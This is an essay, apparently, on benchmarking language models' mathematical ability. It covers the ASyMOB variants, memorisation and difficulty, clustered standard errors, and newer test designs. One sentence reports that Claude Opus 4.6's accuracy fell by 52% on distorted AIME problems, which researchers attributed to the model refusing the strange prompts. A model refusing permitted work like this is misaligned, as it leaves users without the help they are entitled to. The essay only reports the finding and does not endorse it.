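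SymPy on its own would have scored 39.2%, more than GPT-4o did with code. It solved all the seeds, as expected, because Shalyt and colleagues had used algebra software to choose and check them. But it solved only 21.9% of the equivalence variants and couldn't reduce two of the five hard identities to 1. WolframAlpha, another algebra program, gave a wrong answer to the version of the limit above that includes A, B and C.

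They also found an integral that GPT-4o and the algebra programs each failed to solve alone. They solved it by telling GPT-4o to simplify the integral by substitution and then pass it to Mathematica. This is one chosen example, so it shows that the approach can help but not how often.

Later evidence is more favourable to tools. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) tested 15 models on 133 research-level problems, with and without the algebra system SageMath. Access to SageMath substantially narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models. Strong models needed three or four calls, mainly to check answers they had already worked out, while weaker ones used their whole allowance of calls searching for a solution by computation. The benefit of code in ASyMOB may also have depended as much on how the models used it as on their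 mathematical ability.

### Long formulas: skill or patience?

The equivalence changes are the hardest part of the set for most models. A model that can find a limit can still fail because it mishandles a long formula. Shalyt and colleagues checked that the models could simplify each identity on its own, so failures on the combined question come from having to do everything at once.

They defend the design by saying that similar clutter turns up in the middle of long derivations, for example after a substitution. They also say the questions are diagnostic probes and don't represent the problems people usually pose. Both points are reasonable, but such a variant only adds some simplification to the seed's mathematics, so the extra failures measure the ability to simplify.

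DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share the same underlying model, but R1 has extra training in long reasoning. R1 beat V3 by 15 points on symbolic changes and by 41 points on equivalence changes, which have the longest formulas. The training probably improved several things at once, but the much larger gain on equivalence changes suggests that a large part of what those questions test is whether a model keeps working through a long problem.

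Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) studied a similar effect directly in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*. They gave a model between 3 and 20 questions in one prompt, each of which it had answered correctly three times out of three when asked alone. One of their eight question sets was 1,000 indefinite integrals with random coefficients. Accuracy fell on every set except two that need very little reasoning. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on GPQA Diamond when ten questions shared a prompt.

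The models wrote less working per question when they were given more questions at once. In a typical case the amount was proportional to k^(−0.54), where k is the number of questions, so with ten questions each got about 29% of the working it would have had alone. All questions lost about the same share, but the failures were on those that needed long solutions. Nearly all the responses were well short of the length limit, so the models had room to write more.

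In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models became less accurate when they worked through several AIME problems in a row, and they attribute this to attention. While working on the last problem, the models' middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier ones. The two explanations could both be right, and under either one a model can fail at an integral it is able to solve.

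This supports the patience explanation only by analogy, because separate questions in one prompt differ from several identities inside one limit. A proper test would count how much working each model wrote on ASyMOB's equivalence questions, and give the models more room or firmer instructions to continue. Until then, the symbolic variants are the better guide to skill at calculus, though they make up only 1,348 of the 35,368 questions.

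### Does a drop show memorisation?

Shalyt and colleagues think the fall in scores suggests "reliance on pattern memorization". They present this as extending to algebra GSM-Symbolic's conclusion about word problems, that models don't carry out genuine logical reasoning.

Extra difficulty would also lower the score. A model that has memorised nothing and gets each step right 97% of the time solves 74% of ten-step problems and 47% of 25-step problems, which is almost exactly the drop from the seeds to the full set. Golikov and colleagues place ASyMOB among benchmarks that deliberately make the mathematics more complex.

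The pattern across models is also consistent with the full set being harder than the seeds. ASyMOB divides each model's score on the full set by its score on the seeds, which gives about 0.83 for the top three models, 0.63 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.42 for GPT-4o. The paper suggests that the best models may have suddenly become more robust.

The jump mostly disappears if you compare odds. For o4-mini, going from 95% to 78.1% cuts the odds of success from 19 to 1 to 3.6 to 1, a factor of about 5. For GPT-4.1, going from 79% to 48.9% cuts them from 3.8 to 1 to roughly even, a factor of about 4. Across the 13 models without code, the factor ranges from 3 to 7, and the top three fall between 4.3 and 5.3, in the middle of the range. In item response theory terms, the variants behave like questions that are about 1.5 units harder for every model. The seed scores come from only 100 questions, so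 a modest difference in robustness is still possible, but these results can be explained without one.

Shalyt and colleagues have a better argument in the variants where every letter becomes 1. These are mathematically identical to the seed and only a few characters longer, yet some models lost half or more of their successes on them. Neither length nor harder algebra can explain the drop. The models may have learned the seed from their training data and failed to recognise it with a few 1s added, or they may be easily confused by unusual notation.

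To measure how much a leaked seed could help, they put the seed and its answer in the prompt and asked the model to solve the variant.

| Model | Gain when every letter is 1 | Average gain on three harder types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 points | 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 5.1 points |
| Nemotron Super | 43.5 points | 6.8 points |

The harder variants used three letters or three-digit numbers. Shalyt and colleagues conclude that contamination can't distort results on them much, and they consider these gains a likely upper limit on the effect of training on the seeds.

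I doubt that it is a safe upper limit.

The prompt contained the answer but not the method, and a model could have seen full worked solutions in training. The published averages also leave out the equivalence variants, which make up over half of ASyMOB. These variants always have the same answer as their seed question, so a leaked seed would help most on them. Leaked seeds may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on equivalence changes than on symbolic ones, although it could also have done better by noticing that the added expressions equal 1.

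Shalyt and colleagues recommend regenerating the questions before testing each new model. This changes the numbers in about 41% of them. The symbolic variants would stay the same because they are written by hand, and the equivalence variants because they already include every combination. A developer could also train a model on questions made the same way. Shalyt and colleagues would welcome this, reasoning that a model that improves on regenerated questions has learned some mathematics. But it may only have learned to remove factors equal to 1, which would raise its ASyMOB score without improving its integration.

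*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) ran a more direct test by deleting the question from maths problems. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, with GPT-4o doing so in 36.6% of cases. Their working matched what they wrote for the complete problem, which suggests that their training data contained very similar problems. This isn't conclusive, because a reader can often guess what a problem is going to ask.

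*MATH-Perturb* separates simple changes to a problem, which preserve the pattern of the solution, from hard ones, after which the original steps no longer work. A model that had memorised a method would do well after simple changes but fail after hard ones because it would still use the old method. Its wrong answers would be evidence of this, since they would be right for the original problem.

Unusual presentation matters much less for the strongest current models than it used to. Golikov and colleagues applied 13 reversible distortions to AIME problems, such as writing every word backwards or weaving two problems together, and told the models how to undo them. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some open-weight models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, which they attribute to the model refusing the strange prompts. A model that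 decodes the text recovers the original problem, so this test can't rule out memory, but it shows that these models can cope with very awkward notation.

### Arithmetic and number sense

Narrow sets are older than ASyMOB. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, included ten sets of 2,000 arithmetic problems each. After seeing some worked examples, the largest model scored 100% on adding two-digit numbers, 80.4% on three digits, 25.5% on four and 9.3% on five. One overall arithmetic score would have hidden this drop. The researchers also searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems and found only 17 of the 2,000, which is better evidence against memorisation than any change in scores.

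*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer set, NumericBench, which covers six abilities: recognising numbers, arithmetic, finding a value, comparing values, summarising them and continuing a sequence. It has 12,000 arithmetic problems, 500 for each combination of operation and number length, which is enough to measure accuracy on each to within about 4 percentage points. Models did about equally well on addition, subtraction and division, but far worse on multiplication.

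GPT-4o did badly on several of the other abilities. When asked to count the separate numbers in a string of letters and digits, it was right 18.2% of the time for strings of 50 characters and 4.2% of the time for strings of 200. On eight-option questions about lists of numbers, it scored 41.7% for finding a value and 11.6% for summarising, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Three undergraduates got everything right except the sequences, where they scored 52.6%.

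The low scores only partly reflect difficulty with numbers. The questions on share prices and weather each come with about 27,000 tokens of data, so they also test whether a model can find its place in a very long text. Li, Chen and colleagues tested no reasoning models, partly because of the cost, so the results give little evidence about today's leading systems.

Ni tested newer models on parts of NumericBench and on the bare-number tasks of Number Cookbook, which come in two length ranges. Ni ran Gemini 3 at both minimal and high thinking settings.

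| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number Cookbook, usual lengths | 76.6% | 82.2% | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Number Cookbook, longer numbers | 40.2% | 50.0% | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| NumericBench, number lists | 98.3% | 33.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 96.8% | 75.7% | 26.4% | 78.2% |

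GPT-5.4 is last on Number Cookbook and first on everything else. This fits Ni's view that the first kind of test doesn't predict the second, but some of the scores are hard to believe. Gemini 3 got 26.4% on GSM-Symbolic with minimal thinking, while Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, got 80.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the version with an added clause (85.5%) than on the easier main version. Faults in prompting or in reading the answers are a more likely cause than weak arithmetic, and they could have affected the other rows too.

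Comparing Gemini 3 with itself is safer, since both runs went through the same system. More thinking raised its score by 21.6 points on the longer numbers and lowered it by 6.1 points on the usual lengths, and it used 21 times as many tokens per question. For long numbers, as for long formulas, much of what looks like a missing skill depends on how much working the model does.

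## Do thousands of generated variants count as thousands of questions?

ASyMOB has 35,368 questions, but they all come from 100 seed questions. A model that can't do the integral in one seed will probably fail most of the roughly 350 questions a program made from it, and those failures mostly repeat the same information. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster. The ordinary standard error treats every question as independent, so it is too small when questions are clustered.

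### What another variant is worth

The intra-cluster correlation is the usual measure of how similar the results within a cluster are. It is also written ρ, but it is unrelated to the correlation between two models. It is 0 when the results on a seed's variants are unrelated, and 1 when a model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. It is also the share of the total variance that lies between seeds. If a model's success rates on the seeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between seeds is 1/12 out of a total of 1/4, so ρ is 1/3.

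Now suppose a test has m variants of each seed, and each result has variance v. For independent results, the average over one seed's variants would have variance v/m. Related results also vary together, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρv to the variance of the sum. The variance of the average becomes

(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor on the right is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With S seeds, that is

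S × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, this figure approaches S/ρ and never passes it. The table shows what 100 seeds are worth.

| ρ | 1 variant each | 10 variants | 50 variants | 350 variants | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 100 | 613 | 1,129 | 1,376 | 1,429 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 357 | 463 | 494 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 182 | 196 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 110 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

At ρ = 0.5, going from 10 variants per seed to 350 means running 35 times as many questions, but it adds the equivalent of 17 independent ones.

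The same ceiling applies to repeatedly asking a model the same question. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most repetitive model, it projects that ten more ratings would raise the figure from 1.116 to only 1.123.

### Measuring the clustering

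Nobody knows ρ before running a test, and real clusters differ in size. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends avoids both problems because it is calculated directly from the results. It starts with the ordinary variance and adjusts it for every pair of questions in the same cluster. A pair raises the variance if the model got both questions right or both wrong, and lowers it if the model got only one right. If results within pairs match no more often than chance, these adjustments cancel and leave the ordinary standard error. If they always match, each cluster counts as one question.

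Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns follow from the measured ratios if the clusters in each test are about the same size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied ρ | Effective questions |
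| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |

Ten versions of an MGSM problem are therefore worth fewer than three separate problems.

Clustering the standard errors can change whether one model's lead over another is significant. In Miller's invented comparison, Dreadnought beats Galleon on MGSM by 78.0% to 75.3%. With ordinary standard errors of 0.9 points each, the gap is significant even without pairing. Clustering raises each standard error to about 1.6 points, and the paired confidence interval for the gap runs from 6.1 points in Dreadnought's favour to 0.7 in Galleon's, so the lead could be noise. Miller suggests publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions so readers can spot such cases.

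The method needs a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the standard minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests of 100 questions or fewer and found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every size.

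### How many questions is ASyMOB worth?

Shalyt and colleagues examine this in an appendix. Treating all 35,368 questions as independent gives 95% intervals of about 0.5 points either way, which they call unrealistically narrow. They think counting only the 100 seeds would be too cautious, because the variants differ from one another. As a compromise, they remove the two most predictable influences on a result, question difficulty and model strength, and then measure how much clustering is left.

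They estimate how hard each question is for one model from how the other 17 set-ups did on it. They then shift the estimates up or down until the model's expected total matches its actual total. This gives each model an expected chance of success on each question. If that chance is 0.7, the residual is +0.3 when the model is right and −0.7 when it is wrong. Unrelated residuals mostly cancel when added up over a seed's variants, so a large total means that the model did unexpectedly well or badly on the whole family.

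The intervals from these seed totals average about 2.4 points either way, nearly five times as wide as the ordinary ones. Shalyt and colleagues equate this precision to that of about 1,440 independent questions, so the design effect is 35,368/1,440, or about 25. With an average of 354 variants per seed, that implies a ρ of about 0.07 and a limit of about 1,500 independent questions.

The benchmark's effective size is therefore already within 4% of its ceiling. Ten times as many variants would raise it only from 1,440 to about 1,490. Spreading the same 35,368 questions over 200 seeds of the same kind would raise it to about 2,780, and spreading them over 707 seeds, with 50 variants each, to about 8,300. Writing those seeds would take the most work, since people have to choose, solve and check each one by hand.

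ASyMOB could also be much smaller with little loss of precision in its overall scores. Fifty variants per seed would make 5,000 questions with an effective size of about 1,170. Based on the costs Shalyt and colleagues list, running the full set on all 18 set-ups cost about $10,500, and running 5,000 questions would have cost about $1,500.

### New numbers or new seeds

An interval of 0.5 points is reasonable for predicting a model's score on newly generated variants of the same 100 seeds, but far too narrow for predicting its score on new seeds.

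The 2.4-point interval accounts for a model being unusually good or bad at particular seeds, but it is calculated as if the general difficulty of the questions were known. A new set of seeds might be harder, which would lower every model's score. The controls remove that source of variation, because the difficulty estimates already reflect which seeds are hard for all the models. The ρ of 0.07 therefore measures only the clustering that remains after the controls, and the effective size of 1,440 doesn't apply to a raw score.

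The ρ for raw scores is probably larger. If it were 0.28, as in MGSM, ASyMOB would be equivalent to about 350 independent questions, and a score of 78% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Shalyt and colleagues could calculate the actual value by applying Miller's formula to the results they already have.

The 2.4-point interval is more relevant for comparing models on these seeds, since a harder set of seeds would affect both models. If the residuals of two models are unrelated, their overall scores need to differ by about 3.4 points for the gap to be significant. GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 48.9% to 46.3%, is about seven ordinary standard errors, but only about one and a half after clustering.

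Clustering matters even more for scores on single topics. ASyMOB has 3,018 questions on hypergeometric functions, all from ten seeds. Shalyt and colleagues point to GPT-4o's strong result on these questions when it could run code. It scored 49.6%, which was 14.3 points above its overall score. The ordinary standard error on that topic is 0.9 points. With MGSM's ρ it would be about 8 points, so the topic score would be less than two standard errors above the overall score.

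The appendix checks whether the seed effects are real. If a model did unexpectedly badly on a seed's symbolic variants, it usually did so on the numeric ones too, with a median correlation of 0.78 between the two sets of residuals. This correlation can be high even when ρ is small because it compares averages over many variants, where most of the luck cancels out. Correlations with the result on the original seed question were only 0.30 to 0.43, partly because that result is a single right or wrong answer.

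### An industrial test with 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a test of industrial maintenance built from 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as boilers and chillers. Each rule links sensor readings to the repairs a technician should consider. A program turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, of which 5,180, about 44 per rule, ask for the most relevant repair. For these 5,180 questions, the paper reports an average ρ of 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective size of about 130 questions, only slightly more than the number of rules.

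Other figures in the paper imply a much lower ρ. When De Silva and colleagues calculated intervals with the rule as the unit, they were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective size of about 500. The spread of results doesn't fit a ρ of 0.9 either. If ρ were that high, models would nearly always get a rule's questions all right or all wrong, but they did so in only 7.3% of cases.

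The reported figure may measure how reliable a rule's average is, not how alike two single questions are. With 44 questions per rule and a ρ of 0.2, the reliability of the average would be about 0.92, close to the reported 0.896.

The test can't separate the two best models, whether they are compared by question (p = 0.15) or by rule (p = 0.51). The paper also ranks models with chess-style Elo ratings and describes Claude Opus 4.6 as having a clean lead. But the margins of error for those ratings are too small because they come from resampling questions instead of rules.

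### Five versions of an AIME problem

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) made variants of competition problems by replacing numbers with variables and working out a general answer by hand. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, and its variants replace the 1s with other numbers. The 30 problems in the 2025 AIME became 130 questions, with up to five variants per problem. Five of the 30 couldn't be varied.

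Each model gets a loose score, which is its average over all variants, and a strict score, which credits a problem only if the model solves every variant. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 had a loose score of 75.2% and a strict score of 61.3%. If its results on the variants were independent, the strict score would be only about 33%, because a model that solves 75% of variants would rarely solve five in a row. The actual strict score is much closer to the loose score, so the model tended to solve or fail the variants of a problem together. A standard model of clustered results fits both scores when ρ is about 0.6.

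With that ρ, the 130 questions are equivalent to a little over 40 independent questions, compared with 30 for the original exam. DeepSeek-R1's score of 75.2% should then have a standard error of between 6 and 7 points. Yao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.5 and say that variants make the evaluation more stable. They got that figure by resampling the model's answers to a fixed set of problems, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

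The strict score is also hard to interpret. A model that solved each variant 95% of the time, with independent errors, would have a strict score of 77% on problems with five variants, even if it had memorised nothing. Yao and colleagues report that models trained with reinforcement learning lost an average of 72.9% of their score on the 2025 AIME under the strict rule, and they treat such drops as evidence of overfitting. On the loose score, which is the fairer comparison with the original exam, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.5% to 75.2%.

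### Gains that depended on the unit

Clustering can also weaken a claim that a model has improved. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on small programs the model had written, using an interpreter's output as the correct answer. Each of four runs had three rounds of training, and the runs differed only in their random numbers. The exam asked what each of 889 programs would print, all of them generated from 25 templates.

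All 12 improvements were significant in a question-level test. When Schröder grouped the questions by template, the gains in the first two rounds held up, but the third-round gain was clearly above zero in only one of the four runs. In one of the other runs, the newly trained model got 93 questions right that its predecessor had got wrong, and got 39 wrong that its predecessor had got right. Under the question-level test, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance was about one in 700,000, but the interval that allowed for the templates included zero. The gains must have been very uneven across templates.

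The question-level test supports the claim that one version of the model answers more of these 889 questions than another. The clustered interval applies to programs from templates of this kind. Schröder adds that only repeated training runs can support a claim about the method, and that four runs are very few.

The third-round gain was probably real, though. It averaged 2.9 points over the four runs on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs from 78 templates, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.0 that accounted for variation across both templates and runs. Averaging over runs and tripling the number of templates made it possible to detect a gain that 889 questions from 25 templates could not establish.

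### Where variants buy power

Variants are much more useful for measuring the effect of a change to a question. To test whether large numbers make integrals harder, a tester can generate one group of variants with small numbers and another with large numbers from each seed, then subtract one group's success rate from the other's. This paired comparison mostly cancels out the seed's difficulty, because a hard seed lowers both rates.

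With S seeds and m variants of each kind per seed, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

√( (2v(1 − ρ)/m + τ²) / S )

Here τ is the standard deviation of the effect between seeds. The effect varies because large numbers may make one integral much harder and barely affect another. Extra variants shrink the term containing m towards zero, whatever the value of ρ, so only τ limits how much they help.

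Suppose there are 100 seeds, ρ is 0.3 and the model succeeds about half the time. If the change has the same effect on every seed, the standard error of the measured effect is 5.9 points with one variant of each kind per seed, 1.9 with ten and 0.8 with fifty. Using a different 100 seeds for each kind would give about 4 points, even with fifty variants per seed. If the effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error with shared seeds and fifty variants rises from 0.8 to 1.3, still about a third of the error with separate seeds.

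Comparing variants with the original question, as GSM-Symbolic does, is less efficient because each template has only one original. With 50 variants per template and the same assumptions as before, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, nearly all of it from the 100 answers to the original questions. Comparing two kinds of variant avoids this limit, since a program can generate many of both.

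The analysis also has to keep variants of the same template together. When Długosz and colleagues re-analysed GSM-Symbolic, they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, 2,000 times for each model and prompt. They compare ignoring the templates to the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, in which a researcher tests a few words or sentences and draws a conclusion about language in general. But pairing removes only what the two versions of a question share, so it can't separate the effect of GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers from the effect of unfamiliar questions.

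In ASyMOB, most models did slightly better on questions with four added letters than on those with three. But 35 of the 48 four-letter questions come from the seven easier seeds that allow five letters, so this comparison mixes the effect of adding letters with differences in difficulty between seeds. Pairing each seed's four-letter versions with its own three-letter versions would remove those differences.

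Shalyt and colleagues make a better-matched comparison between variants with added letters and variants with single-digit numbers in the same places. Both kinds are equally long and come from the same seeds, but the versions with letters were harder. So neither length nor an unusually hard set of seeds can explain the gap.

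## Is a narrow set better than a harder, fresher or adaptive one?

Besides writing many questions on one skill, benchmark makers have responded to saturation with far harder questions, a steady supply of new ones, questions matched to each model's level, and rewordings of old ones. Each of these alternatives has a drawback, usually lower statistical power.

### Open problems

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is saturated, so the obvious next step is mathematics that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially hard and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom require a model to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model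 gets one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. When two equally good systems differ on two problems, one of them will solve both half the time, so a score of 2 against 0 doesn't show which system is better. A system would have to solve at least six problems, or 9% of the set, for its lead over a system that solves none to be statistically significant.

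A score of zero is also consistent with a range of true success rates. A system with a true success rate of 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's score, would fail all 68 problems one time in 20. The Wilson interval for Astra's score runs from about 1% to 10%. The four systems that scored zero could differ greatly without the benchmark showing it, which is the floor effect.

Repeating the attempts gave better evidence than the score did. Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. Its two successes were not luck, so it is probably better than the other four systems on those two problems. It also solved three more problems at least once. All these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, and solved only five problems in total.

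Greg Burnham of Epoch AI concedes that open problems may not suit simple accuracy scores, but argues that each one is "a valuable case study in its own right". Problem 1, for example, is a 1931 conjecture by Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Astra disproved it during the benchmark run, but the result didn't count towards its 3% score because it cost $405. That proof shows more about what AI can do for mathematics than the score does.

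A case study can't show which of two systems to use, though, and the supply of cases shrinks as problems are solved. By 29 October 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone. Epoch AI can drop solved problems when it compares models trained after the solutions came out, but the 51 left would presumably be harder, which would make the floor effect worse.

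Requiring proofs in Lean also tests two skills at once, as word problems do, because a model may find an argument but fail to formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

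### Ten problems and thirty referees

First Proof, a non-profit project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published, so every problem is known to have a solution. For the third batch, in October 2026, the solutions were at most 12 pages long, and thirty experts met to grade the answers of five AI systems. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that calls GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine of the ten problems. Astra on its own solved seven, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

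Ten problems are enough to separate very unequal systems. If ProofCouncil and the Kimi system were equally good, a 9–0 split would occur about 0.4% of the time. But a system that solves nine and one that solves seven can disagree on at most four problems, which is too few for a statistically significant difference. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 in total, against $36 for Astra alone, so most users would consider cost as well as the two-problem difference when choosing between them.

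The third batch is also nearly saturated. ProofCouncil and Astra each solved two more problems than in the previous one, and every problem was solved by at least one system. Hard benchmarks give less information when scores are near zero or near the maximum, and a designer has to guess, months ahead, how capable the best models will be.

### Burnham's recipe

In his May 2026 newsletter, Burnham traces saturation to four features of the classic tests: text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks and experts who still beat the models. He advises designers to give up at least one of the four.

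His example of a task that isn't text-only comes from Epoch AI, whose staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. For longer tasks, he suggests playing many games in a row, since people get good at a game that way. For work that is hard to grade, he suggests judging models the way people already judge one another, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions. Tasks beyond human experts include open problems and optimisation tasks with no maximum score.

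A thousand ordinary integrals would keep all four features, but a narrow benchmark can also include problems that experts haven't solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a set of 101 open problems, some of which ask for an exact formula for a quantity known only numerically. A program accepts a formula if it matches the number to high precision. A designer could build a whole set from integrals whose values are known only numerically. A match would be strong evidence that a formula is correct, but not a proof. Some of the integrals might have no neat formula at all, and early scores might be close to zero.

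### New questions every month

MathArena instead replaced the questions and kept the difficulty roughly where models could be measured. For its first version, Balunovic and colleagues tested models on contests as soon as the contests took place. Because contests are short, each model answered every question four times. They then estimated a range of possible ranks for each model using a paired permutation test, which checks how often randomly swapping two models' results gives a gap at least as large as the real one. GPT-5's range was first to fourth, and Grok 4's was first to fifth.

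The margins of error on the scores themselves are less convincing. GPT-5 scored 91.3%, with a margin of 2.4 points, on four contests totalling 130 questions. That margin is right only if the 520 answers, four per question, are independent, but answers to the same question tend to agree, as do answers to variants of one seed question. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large (the design effect) and the margin grows to about 3.8 points.

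The contests then saturated. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME and on a harder university-run contest, and Dekoninck and colleagues have retired all the contests. Their current questions come from newly published research papers. A language model rejects about 95% of the papers based on their abstracts, then writes and checks a question from the full text of each remaining paper. A person reviews the results. Each edition of ArXivMath, the final-answer set, costs about $100 in model calls and takes one day of human work. It is retired after three months, before many models can train on it. Models almost always score very similarly on editions from before and after their release, which suggests that contamination is low.

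ArXivMath stays small because its questions expire. It has 157 active questions, enough to detect a gap of about 7 points between models that score near 90% and answer each question once. Averaged over the August, September and October editions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored about 93%, Gemini 4 Argon 84% and Opus 5.5 83%. The set can separate Sol from the other two models, but it can't show which of those two is better. At about 50 new questions a month, collecting 1,000 would take 20 months, and by then the oldest would have been public for well over a year.

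New questions protect a score against memorisation, but they can still be too easy or too hard, so someone has to set their difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues made the August edition harder on purpose, and Sol still scored 96.5% on it. On ArXivLean, which asks for proofs in Lean, models would score near zero if a reviewer didn't first remove statements whose proofs would be impractical to write in Lean.

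### Questions chosen for each model

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* adapts the difficulty of the test to the model's answers. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 earlier models. A new model starts with a fixed question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that gives the most information at that level, so a right answer usually leads to a harder question.

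They tested this on versions of six models saved at various points in training, using six benchmarks, including GSM8K. The table compares adaptive choice with the usual practice of scoring a random sample. The rank error measures how badly a score on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on a related one. The fluctuation measures how much the score changes from one saved version to the next. Lower is better for both.

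| Questions asked | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions did almost as well as 500 random ones. Adaptive selection also avoids broken questions, because these tend to separate stronger models from weaker ones poorly. In samples of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average and adaptive selection 0.01. A tester can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. In one example, this took from about 20 to more than 80 questions, depending on the stage of training.

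The rank errors come from tests of knowledge and common sense, so they don't show that the method predicts mathematical ability better. The method also can't add information that the question pool lacks. If none of the 102 earlier models solved a question, the estimates don't show whether it is slightly or vastly too hard for them, so the method is weakest for a new model that beats them all. On a saturated test, choosing questions adaptively mostly reduces the number needed to get a poor measurement.

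Adaptive testing would work much better with a narrow generator that has a difficulty setting. A program can make multiplication questions harder without limit by adding digits. Two models would then answer different questions, so a tester would lose the twofold saving from pairing, but the information gained from questions at the right level can be much larger than that loss.

### The same questions in other words

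A saturated benchmark may still contain differences that don't show up when each question has only one wording. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and four other benchmarks, and other models to check that the meaning was unchanged. They kept questions with at least five valid wordings, and these typically had seven to ten. A question's "accessibility" is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly.

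Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how accessible their correct answers are. Suppose one model always solves 80% of the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves each question 80% of the time. If a user needs right answers to all five rewordings of a question, the first model succeeds on 80% of questions and the second on 33%. If one right answer in five is enough, the first still succeeds on 80% and the second on nearly 100%. Among 118 pairs of models with almost equal averages, Faghih and colleagues found that about half changed order between these two criteria.

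Four models had accuracies within 2.8 points of each other on GSM8K, but the share of questions they got right in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points (confidence interval 8.6 to 13.7). A typical model answered 20% to 24% of the questions in GSM8K and MATH-500 correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others.

Random slips could produce much of that figure. A model that answers any wording correctly 97% of the time would miss at least one of eight wordings on 22% of questions. Faulty rewordings could also contribute. If 2% of the accepted rewordings changed the meaning, about 15% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording. Neither problem explains the whole effect. In a separate test, two different wordings produced different results more often than two attempts at the same wording for all four models tested on GSM8K. Faulty rewordings would also hurt all models, so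 they can't easily explain an 11-point gap between two of them.

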